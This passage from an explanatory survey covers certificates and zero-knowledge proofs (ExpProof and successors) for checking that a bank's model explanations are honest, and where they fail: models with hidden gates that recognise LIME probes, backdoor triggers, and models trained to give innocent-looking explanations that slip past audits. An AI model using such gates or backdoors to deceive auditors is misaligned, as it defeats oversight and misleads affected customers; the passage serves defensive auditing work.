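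In a test on IMDb film reviews with backdoor triggers, the top five words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values calculated on the base model. The analyst still has to recognise those words as suspicious. The certificate applies only to voting systems of this kind and to attacks that change few features, so it does not cover faint changes across a whole image. Wang and Jia leave certificates for general models to future work.

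### Proving that a secret model produced the explanation

All these certificates assume that somebody calculates the explanation honestly. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) built *ExpProof*, a system that lets a customer check this for LIME without seeing the model.

The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights. The commitment reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later pass off different weights as the committed ones. For each application, the bank then returns the output, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer check that the bank carried out a calculation correctly on its secret data without seeing that data.

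The bank could still cheat by choosing LIME's random probes to suit itself. ExpProof therefore generates them from two random numbers, one that the bank committed to in advance and one that the customer sends with the application.

The bank supplies the fitted weights together with numbers that set a lower limit on the best achievable error, because repeating LIME's fitting step inside the proof would be slow. If the error of the supplied weights is close to that limit, the fit must be nearly optimal.

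Yadav and colleagues tested neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and forests of five or six trees, on income and credit data. For standard LIME on the neural networks, the bank took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce a proof and the customer took 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant that starts from the nearest point with a different label took almost five minutes.

These proofs prevent several kinds of fairwashing. The bank cannot decide with one model and explain another, or invent a new model for each rejected customer. If it has fixed LIME's settings in advance, it also cannot change them for an awkward case. If auditors and customers check their proofs against the same public commitment, the bank cannot show auditors a fairer model than the one it uses on customers.

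### When the committed model is itself dishonest

A valid proof shows that the bank followed the procedure, but the procedure can still give a false explanation. The gate in Slack and colleagues' attack is part of the model, so a bank could commit to the whole model, run LIME exactly as agreed and prove that the result is correct, even though the explanation describes only the harmless part. The customer's random number changes which probes LIME uses, but the gate may still recognise them as probes.

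The same is true of a backdoor. The trigger is part of the input and the backdoor is part of the committed weights, so the false label and the false explanation both come with valid proofs. With a language model, a proof could show that the committed model wrote a reason, but neither a proof nor a groundedness check can show that the reason had anything to do with the label.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop a provider from training a biased model to give innocent-looking explanations. They suggest adding a proof of training, which shows that the committed model came from a particular dataset and training procedure. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost, a popular method for building boosted decision trees. A proof of training could expose a hidden penalty that steers the explanations, but an attacker might hide the manipulation in the training data instead,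 as Noppel reports for Makrut.

Certificates of a model's fairness or accuracy have a related weakness. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate based on data the provider knew in advance may not hold on new data, and recommends using independent test data.

### Successors and cost

Later systems prove other calculations or handle larger models. *ZK-Value* (2026) proves that Shapley scores for training records were computed correctly. These scores measure how much each record contributes to a model, but they don't explain a decision about an applicant. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) report practical proving times for classifiers and small language models without special hardware. Their system proves a model's output, and LIME would need a separate proof for each of its hundreds of probes.

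*Beyond Training*, an assessment from September 2026, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and that the extra computation they require for frontier models was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

Companies mostly use trusted hardware instead, according to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a proposal for proving fair-lending statistics. A bank runs its calculation in a protected part of a processor, and the examiner relies on the hardware manufacturer's confirmation that the right program ran. A backdoored model would run there with its backdoor intact.
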